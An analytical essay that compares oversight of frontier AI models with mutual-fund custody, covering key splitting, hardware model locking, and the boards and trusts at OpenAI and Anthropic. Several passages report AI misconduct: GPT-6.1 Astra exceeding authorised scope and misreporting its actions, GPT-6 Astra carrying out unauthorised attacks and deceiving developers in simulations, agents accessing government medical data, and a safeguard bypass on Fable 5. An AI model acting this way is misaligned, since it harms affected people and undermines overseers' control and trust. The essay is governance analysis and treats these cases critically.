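The first holder alone knows only that the key plus the slope equals 16. The key could be 11 with a slope of 5, 3 with a slope of 13, or 12 with a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope. Because the creator chose the slope at random, the share leaves all 17 keys equally likely. A number below 17 is easy to guess, so a real system uses a modulus with more than 70 digits.

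The creator can require three shares by using a parabola, which takes three points to determine. If any *k* of *n* shares are enough to recover the key, *k* holders acting together can release it and *n* − *k* + 1 can block its release. When two of three shares are required, no single holder can release the key or block its release.

Requiring every share would give each holder a veto, but it would make the service fragile. Suppose each of three holders is unavailable on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. The key would be unavailable on about 11 days a year if all three must respond, but on only about one day every nine years if any two are enough.

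Each holder can check the machine's attestation and send its share of the key, encrypted, to the protected area, where the software combines the shares into the whole key. The holders therefore do not have to meet, and none of them sees the whole key. Whoever creates the key has all of it at that moment, however, so the developer would have to create it inside a protected area too, or the holders would have to trust that the developer had kept no copy.

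### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in protected hardware, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys in this way. Pogorelec (2026) explains the commercial reason in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Some customers insist on running a developer's model on machines they control, for instance in a cloud that stays within their country's borders. Once the weights are on those machines, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

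The manifest is a file that sets out the conditions for unlocking a particular model. It identifies the exact weights, lists the fingerprints of the approved software, and specifies the evidence that the hardware must supply. That evidence can include attestations from the main processor and from the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique gives the details in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

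The developer and a custodian both sign the policy. In Siddique's example, the developer approves the software and the custodian runs the service that releases the key. The manifest that the service will accept must be fixed in advance. Otherwise a customer could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys, and present it as the policy.

The public demonstration creates a manifest, signs it with the developer's and custodian's keys, and makes two requests for the key that the program holds. The first request contains an approved software fingerprint, so the program releases the key. The second contains a different fingerprint, as if someone had modified the software, and the program does not release the key because that fingerprint is not on the approved list.

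This shows that the rules for releasing a key work as written, but it does not test the hardware. Pogorelec reports that the custodian's part and the customer's part run together in one ordinary program, with made-up attestations, a placeholder key, and no model. The standard's 91 tests all pass, but they too use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is more relevant evidence, though it still falls short of a test on a frontier model. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them, and the system would also have to protect the data passing between them.

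Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer". This is the reverse of mutual fund custody, which restrains the adviser. The developer helps write the conditions, and the customer has to meet them. The manifest would not stop the developer from publishing the weights, or from running the model after alarming test results, because the developer still has the original file.

The same software could restrain a developer if the developer's own machines had to request the key on the same terms as a customer's. The custodian would also have to be independent, and the developer would have to give up every unencrypted copy. A contract or a law would have to require these last two conditions, because they are not technical features that OPAQUE could add to the standard.

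### Model locking

A more ambitious design builds the restriction into the chips developers use to train their models, so that no unencrypted file leaves the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls this "model locking" and traces it to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2024).

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a simpler, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor. Once a training run had used more than a set amount of computing, the secure processor could block the weights from leaving unless it had encrypted them for other approved chips. If sensors detected somebody opening the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing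 thousands of microscopic fuses.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of these chips. Its researchers can test the model on them, but the files they save are useless anywhere else. To run the model for customers in another data centre, the developer applies for a key to an outside body, which assesses the risks and decides whether to grant it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators for this role, and would consider requiring several parties to authorise a release together. This arrangement is much closer to fund custody than OPAQUE's standard is, because it restrains the developer.

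Petrie and colleagues would also let a set number of authorised parties change the secure processor's rules by signing an update. So that operators install the updates, the chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, perhaps every three months. If the parties wanted to stop a model ten days after issuing 90-day licences, the chips could keep running for another 80 days. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work.

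Encryption seems to slow the chip only modestly. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and encrypting each byte takes about 60 operations. Encrypting all of that traffic would therefore take 54 trillion operations a second, about 3 percent of the 1,980 trillion the chip can perform.

Security is less certain. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but did not know whether a government's attackers could defeat the best enclosures, or how much doing so would cost them per chip. An enclosure for an AI chip must also release far more heat than existing ones, which protect small cryptographic processors. The report does not resolve how to recover from a faulty update or from the theft or deletion of a signing key. It acknowledges that governments could use the mechanism for surveillance or excessive control, and proposes legal limits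 and international approval of new rules.

Al Ramiah and colleagues add that model locking does not prevent a developer from misusing a model internally. The developer's staff need to run the model on the locked chips to test it, and they could use that access to do harm. Governments would also have to require developers to train their most powerful models on these chips, since developers could otherwise use the ordinary chips they already own.

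A companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that nobody had prototyped a related idea, chip licences that need the approval of several governments.

### Decrypted weights, older copies and the choice of cipher

Both designs decrypt the weights to run the model. Fully homomorphic encryption can calculate with encrypted numbers directly, but according to *OML* (Cheng, 2025), it takes around 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing. At that rate, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

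A key holder must therefore trust the chips, and so the company that makes them, which is awkward if that company also developed the model. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), Google runs Gemini models in protected areas of its own chips for a service called Private AI Compute. If an outside institution released Gemini's key based on those chips' attestations, it would be relying on Google's assurances about itself.

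Researchers have broken the protections of confidential computing chips in the laboratory, and a key holder cannot tell a genuine attestation from one an attacker has signed with a key extracted from a chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips could withstand well-resourced states, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often make up for weak technology. A key holder taking this approach would release keys only to machines in buildings its inspectors can visit.

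The size of frontier models makes their weights harder to protect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that protected hardware can already secure the weights of smaller models, but that frontier models need better protection on the GPUs themselves.

Encrypting the weights also doesn't secure older copies. During training, a developer regularly saves the weights so that it can resume after a failure. It may later copy the finished weights to test machines, backups and several cloud companies. If the developer leaves any of these copies unencrypted, that copy still works without a key. Model locking could avoid the problem for a model trained entirely on locked chips, but not for existing models.

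The choice of encryption matters more for weights than for many other secrets because a thief can keep an encrypted copy and wait for someone to break the cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher most likely to protect a weights file. The attack did not affect AES as people use it.

The public-key methods that sign attestations and protect the model's key on its way to the machine may need replacing sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement in December that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not. A new key service should use those standards from the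 start. Chips already in data centres may be harder to change if their signing method is fixed in the hardware. Shamir's key splitting would stay secure despite any such discovery, because a single share contains no information about the key.

### When a key holder refuses or disappears

An institution that can stop a dangerous use of a model can also stop a legitimate one. It might refuse for a bad reason, go bankrupt, or have an outage. If permissions last 24 hours, a failure lasting more than a day would shut down a service with millions of users, including any hospitals or emergency services that relied on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

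Longer permissions would make an accidental shutdown less likely, but they would also delay a deliberate one. A better compromise may be to set a different default for each decision. The lack of an answer could block a first release but extend the permission for a model already in service by a week or so. An explicit refusal would end that permission at once.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest guarding against overreach by letting chips return permanently to a basic set of rules that everyone has approved. The equivalent for a model would be a right to keep running the last approved version. This would protect customers from an unreasonable key holder, but nobody could withdraw a version that proved dangerous after its approval.

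Permanently losing the key would be worse than an outage, because a developer that had deleted its unencrypted copies, as the arrangement requires, would have to train the model again. This risk gives even an honest developer a strong reason to keep a secret backup, which would defeat the arrangement. Splitting the key so that it can still be recovered if a share or two is lost makes such a backup less tempting.

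## Boards that oversee releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

An institution that holds the key to a model must know whose approval it needs before releasing it. In a mutual fund, the board can tell the custodian to stop accepting the adviser's orders. OpenAI and Anthropic each have overseers whom ordinary investors do not choose. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. At both companies, however, managers normally decide when to release a model.

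### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a company that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

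The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees owned stakes in OpenAI and expected to sell some of them soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. The Navellier fund's independent directors had also used a power they clearly had, and the fund's investors then brought back the old adviser. At OpenAI the pressure came mostly from the staff, and the board could not run the company without them.

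An independent review found that OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model, but it does show that a board may know little about its company's releases. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A mutual fund's adviser, by contrast, must give the fund's directors the information they reasonably need before they vote on its contract.

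### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, and it became a committee of outside directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said managers would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

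At first the committee had this power only because OpenAI chose to grant it. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the conversion if OpenAI met certain conditions.

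Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them, although it owns only 26 percent of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also announced a condition that the company's directors consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

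Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fund law treats a director of the adviser as an interested person, so by that test none of these directors would count as independent. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thought it would be hard for people with seats on both boards not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

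Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group ordinarily assesses a model before release and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. If he approves the release, it goes ahead unless the board's safety committee steps in, whereas a mutual fund adviser's contract expires unless the fund's independent directors renew it.

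One critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the conditions of the 2025 agreement because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, from October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other measured how it reported its actions.

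It is less clear who made the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part and does not mention a vote by the board or the Safety and Security Committee. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would have fallen to Altman or his designate. The committee might have pressed for it in private, or managers might have acted before the committee had to.

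Shelving the model had a commercial cost. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision is good evidence that managers will sometimes stop a release that their company would have profited from. It is much weaker evidence about the committee, because the committee's power matters only when managers want to release a model and the committee does not, and no such conflict has become public.

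On the day OpenAI's decision became known, the UK's AI Security Institute published test results for GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by deceiving software developers with fake identities. A committee that can halt a release may also need the power to withdraw a model after new tests, just as a fund's board can end the adviser's contract before it expires.

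### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the fund law scholar John Morley co-wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trustees elect four of the directors.

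The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Its chair was Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. They may not directly hold its stock.

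Fund law is similarly strict, because a director who knowingly owns any of the adviser's stock is an interested person. But a fund's independent directors vote on the adviser's contract themselves, and the trustees mostly exercise power through the directors they elect.

The trust elects most of the board's seats, but its appointees have not always been a majority of the directors in office. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, points out that another director, Jay Kreps, left on May 22. That left six directors, three of whom the trust had elected, and the seventh seat was still empty in late October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before Anthropic sold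 shares to the public let the chief executive break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and on electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can outvote all the public shareholders combined.

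If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so a 60–40 split among public shareholders becomes the overall result (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. That would reduce their stake to about 2 percent of the company, but they would keep 50.1 percent of the vote.

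The trust's power over one of its four directors is also limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the trust picks someone for this "designated" seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees.

The trust freely chooses three directors and the founders choose three, so the designated director could decide a divided vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors to fill this committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule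 the trust.

The employees' vote gives a formal role to employees, the group that brought Altman back at OpenAI. They might again side with management, since much of their wealth can depend on the share price. But they know the models better than most outsiders, and might support a trustee's warning that the nominating committee had rejected.

A supermajority of Anthropic's investors may also be able to terminate the trust, according to a paper comparing the two companies that Fortune cites. loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported shortly before the October filing that the trust could also block important company decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. A custodian could not rely on this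 veto without seeing its terms.

### Whether a release needs the board's approval

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's main safety policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They had to tell the board and the trust. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

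Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had elected. They could raise concerns about a model, but the two of them could not outvote the other five directors.

Suppose the trustees hear that managers are about to release a model the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees could advise the managers to wait, and could ask the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace some of them, perhaps after an employee vote over the designated seat. The new board could then order the managers to stop, or dismiss them. This might work for a release planned months ahead, but managers could publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and replacing directors afterward would not bring back the copies.

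The 2023 description of the trust says the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain key actions, but they would have to hear about a release early enough to complete all these steps.

### Fund directors and AI overseers compared

The table compares the people in each arrangement who are supposed to be independent of management. It includes both Anthropic's trustees and its board because the trustees have stricter limits on financial ties, while the board has direct authority over managers.

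| | Independent fund directors | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | Anthropic's trust and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The adviser picks the first ones; existing independent directors usually pick later ones, and shareholders sometimes vote | Foundation directors choose their successors; they also appoint the company's directors | Trustees choose their successors and elect four of seven directors; the founders' share decides the other three |
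| Which ties disqualify | Those on the Act's list, such as working for the adviser or knowingly owning its stock | The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, but many other foundation directors sit on both | Trustees can have no financial stake in the company |
| What they must receive | Whatever they reasonably need to evaluate the adviser's contract | Briefings on safety tests of major models | Advance notice to trustees of certain key actions |
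| What they can veto | The adviser's contract, normally every year | A model's release | The board can overrule managers; no published rule requires its vote on a release |
| To whom they owe duties | The fund and its shareholders | The foundation's mission; on safety, the company's directors must also put that mission first | Directors must balance shareholders, people the company materially affects, and its public purpose |
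| Who can sue | The fund's shareholders and the SEC | State attorneys general, and some of the company's shareholders | Some of the company's shareholders |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power over a release because it can stop one model without replacing anyone, whereas a fund's directors can do little about a single bad investment except threaten to end the adviser's contract. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly free of financial ties than OpenAI's overlapping directors, but they have a less direct way to stop a release.

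The right to information differs more than the table suggests. A fund's directors can specify what information they need, whereas managers choose what to include in a briefing. A board has little chance of making a good decision without information, but having it doesn't guarantee one. The directors of Nations Funds knew about market timing and still exempted a favoured client.

The people a model might harm have very limited rights in either company. Anthropic says in its prospectus that directors must consider "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law lets those people sue to enforce that duty only if they are also shareholders. At a listed company, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The threshold for Anthropic is $2 million, because 2 percent of the company was worth about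 $22 billion at its offering price. Even then, a court will generally accept the directors' judgment if they were well informed and had no personal interest in the outcome.

The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI can act for the public without owning shares, an important advantage. Their role is closer to the SEC's in fund regulation than any shareholder's is. But they have many other duties and would need to learn of a problem before they could enforce the agreement.

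### METR's check on Anthropic's evidence

A board's decision about a model depends heavily on evidence from the company that trained it. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low.

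METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for a board because a conclusion that depends on limited abilities can become false when the next model is more capable, even if every safeguard works as before.

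Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A director who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The SEC's inspectors made a similar mistake when they accepted the records Madoff chose to give them.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside group see this material. The review is also evidence that outside scrutiny can find weaknesses a company's own report understates. But METR's opinion did not bind Anthropic, and no published rule required Anthropic to wait for it before a release. A fund's accountant cannot veto investments either, but the law requires the accountant's examination or audit, so the fund cannot skip it when the result might be embarrassing.

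### Models the companies keep for themselves

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

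OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Axios reported what employees believe, and they can be wrong. But employees see test results that directors may receive only in summary, so widespread doubt among them is a reason for a board to ask for the full results.

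A vote on release would not cover this internal use. If a board refused to release a model, the company could still give thousands of copies access to its networks and use them to write its software and help design the next model. OpenAI said it would keep using the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra to build later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson describes how OpenAI repeatedly failed to secure its models internally. In one incident, its agents accessed Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks.

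OpenAI's committee can also require changes to safety procedures, and that power might extend to internal use. Anthropic's directors have general authority over the company, including what it does with unreleased models. But neither company has to stop and get its overseers' permission when a model first becomes capable enough to be dangerous inside the company. A fund's board, by contrast, approves the adviser's contract before the adviser starts work and can do any harm.

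### Arguments for and against these structures

Supporters see the main benefit as protection from investors. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on the sale of Twitter. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, their duties to shareholders would have required them to accept his offer because it was so far above the company's estimated value. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider other interests, so they could delay a profitable model for safety reasons with much less fear of a successful shareholder lawsuit.

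Founder control at Anthropic adds to this protection, because investors angry about a delay could not vote out directors chosen by the founders or the trust. It equally protects founders who go ahead with a release despite a warning. Founder control is therefore most useful if the founders are more cautious than the investors, and the trust is useful mainly as a check on founders who are not cautious enough.

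Critics also doubt that directors will recognise when the public interest conflicts with the company's. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly. A board that believes its company is more responsible than its rivals could approve almost any release as a public benefit, on the grounds that delay would help those rivals.

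Another weakness is the trustees' limited expertise in AI safety. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston noted that the trust seemed better equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption than with loss of control over AI. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz still considered the trust a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire experts or learn the subject, and a panel of only AI researchers might have professional ties to the laboratories. But at least one or two trustees should be able to tell when a technical briefing omits something important.

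Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission or made the trustees less independent. Fund advisers also choose their first independent directors, and research on fund boards found little consistent benefit from raising the percentage of independent directors. Whether the trust elects four of the seven directors should therefore not be the main test of Anthropic's board.

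Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making the decision. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government could also make bad decisions, or favour a company it depended on. His argument is strongest on competition, because OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust each have authority over only one company. If either body blocks the release of a dangerous model, a rival can still release a similar one, whereas the Investment Company Act binds every registered fund.

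## A fund-style arrangement for one frontier model

The overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic have some power over releases, but both companies own their models, and their managers control the weights. A mutual fund's adviser neither owns nor holds the portfolio, and it loses its contract unless independent directors renew it. Nobody appears to have published a plan that puts a frontier model's developer in the adviser's position.

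The closest proposals divide control of a model without creating a separate owner or board. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) suggested giving each party a different portion of the weights, so that none had the whole model. This needs far less computing than calculating with encrypted numbers, but it is less secure, because one party might be able to train a replacement for the missing portion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considered protected hardware that would run a model only when every party agrees, and called that approach hypothetical.

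The arrangement that follows is invented, as a way of testing the comparison with funds.

### Juniper and its owner

A developer plans to train a model called Juniper. A nonprofit, the Juniper Foundation, will own the weights and hire the developer for a year at a time to train the model, improve it and run it for customers. If customers pay $5 billion a year, the developer keeps nearly all of it, since otherwise nobody would finance the training. The developer pays the foundation a fixed $100 million a year in advance. A percentage of revenue would be riskier, because the foundation would lose income whenever it refused a release.

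The weights are encrypted, and unlocking them takes two key shares. An outside custodian holds one share, and the foundation's security office holds the other. The developer holds neither, because it could otherwise block its own replacement. Each holder leaves a sealed backup with another institution, because losing either share would otherwise make Juniper's weights unreadable. The model runs on approved machines in a cloud company's data centres. Each machine's permission lasts 24 hours and renews automatically unless one of the two holders objects.

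The foundation has seven directors. Five have no ties to the developer, the cloud company, the custodian or a rival developer, and the developer names the other two. The board votes separately on internal use, hosted access and open-weight release.

In an ordinary vote of the seven directors, the developer's two would need to persuade only two of the five independent directors to reach a majority of four. The foundation therefore copies the rule for advisers' contracts and also requires a majority of the independent directors, or three of the five. An open-weight release needs four of the five and 60 days' public notice because it can't be reversed.

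### From training to the release vote

The foundation's ownership has to begin before training. Juniper trains for 90 days, and the software saves the weights every two hours, producing 1,080 versions. The last few dozen are nearly as good as the finished model. If the foundation took over only on the final day, it would own one file while the developer still had many close substitutes. The contract therefore gives the foundation ownership of every saved version, and the training software encrypts each one before storing it.

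One of the developer's engineers could still copy the weights before the software encrypts them, because the engineers run the training machines. An auditor could check the cloud company's logs for unexplained transfers, but might miss one. Chips that never release unencrypted weights would prevent most of this copying, if somebody built them. For a model that already exists, the foundation would have to rely largely on the developer's word that it had deleted its other copies.

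The first vote comes before anyone tests the model. The board lets 50 named employees test Juniper for 30 days but bars them from using it to write the company's software or design Juniper's successor. The key holders approve only the testing program. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to get permission at this point, so this vote would probably change current practice more than the vote on release.

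The board also hires its own evaluators, who work on the same machines as the developer's testers and see the raw results. They discover that Juniper is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The board approves wider internal use with monitoring. A month later it approves hosted access by six votes to one, on the condition that a separate program blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The key holders then add the customer service program to their approved list.

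Later, the developer asks to publish the weights. It has respectable arguments, since Toh and Jain list independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. Three independent directors agree and two do not, leaving the request one vote short of approval. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes intermediate options, such as access for researchers only. The board could allow that on approved machines, but it should treat sending researchers the unencrypted file as an open-weight release, because any of them could pass it on.

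### Withdrawing the model overnight

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in a hurry in June 2026. It had released the model on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

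Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found in tests that other models, including several weaker ones, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Access began to return on July 1, 19 days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, the company promised to search for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

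A cooperative developer can therefore switch off a hosted model within hours without a custodian or a foundation. Juniper's key holders would matter if the developer refused or kept the model running while it disputed the evidence.

Suppose the foundation receives a report that customers are getting working attack code from Juniper. Any two independent directors can suspend the model for 72 hours, and the key holders then stop renewing permissions. Some machines could keep running the model for almost another day, so the contract also requires the cloud company to shut down the servers when the foundation asks. After 72 hours, the service resumes unless three of the five independent directors vote to keep it off and give written reasons.

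That deadline limits the damage from a false alarm, and the alarm over Fable 5 may have been one. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic was defending its own model, but in the first three days a board could have requested evidence such as a comparison with weaker models.

The key holders could not have carried out the order as the government wrote it, because a key unlocks the model for a machine regardless of who is using it. To exclude one group of customers, the foundation would need a program that could tell them apart.

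### Changing the developer

At the end of the year, three independent directors vote against renewing the developer's contract, and the foundation looks for a successor. A fund that changes advisers can leave its portfolio where it is and let the new adviser start giving orders, but Juniper's new developer needs much more than the weights.

The foundation would first need enough computing power to run Juniper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that model weights are unusable without it, and cites the Chinese company Moonshot's advice to run its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more linked AI chips. The foundation could ask the cloud company to keep serving Juniper, but the cloud company might value the old developer's business more than the foundation's.

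The new developer also has to be able to improve the model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) discusses organisations that build on weights published by others. They can train the model further, but they can't rebuild it with different data or a different design unless they also have the original data and methods. These organisations may reach a "dead end" if the first developer stops releasing versions. Juniper's contract therefore requires the developer to deposit its training code, data records and safety software every month. The deposit is encrypted under the same two shares, and the holders open it only after a vote to change developers.

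The old developer still employs the people who trained Juniper, and custody of Juniper's weights does not stop them from training a similar model elsewhere. Customers might follow, as investors followed the old adviser in the Navellier case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret training methods, because some risks do not depend on the properties of any one model. A law would therefore have to require every powerful new model to have an owner like the foundation, or a developer could escape a strict board by training a replacement.

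### If the developer keeps ownership

A weaker version would leave the weights with the developer. The custodian would still hold a key share, and the board would still vote, but under a contract with the developer.

Letting the developer keep ownership of the weights would be much easier to adopt than giving them to a nonprofit. Investors put money into a developer because they expect it to own its models, and few would pay for a training run if a nonprofit owned the result. As the owner, the developer could also borrow against the weights or sell them.

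The drawback is that the custodian's client would be the company it was supposed to restrain. The developer could let the contract expire, appoint a more compliant custodian, or negotiate softer rules. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the weights. The board could stop Juniper but could not give it to anyone else, though this last limit matters less than it seems because changing developers would be very difficult anyway.

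A statute could fix most of these weaknesses by forbidding the developer to end the arrangement or change custodians without a regulator's consent. Separate ownership would then matter mainly in a bankruptcy or a sale.

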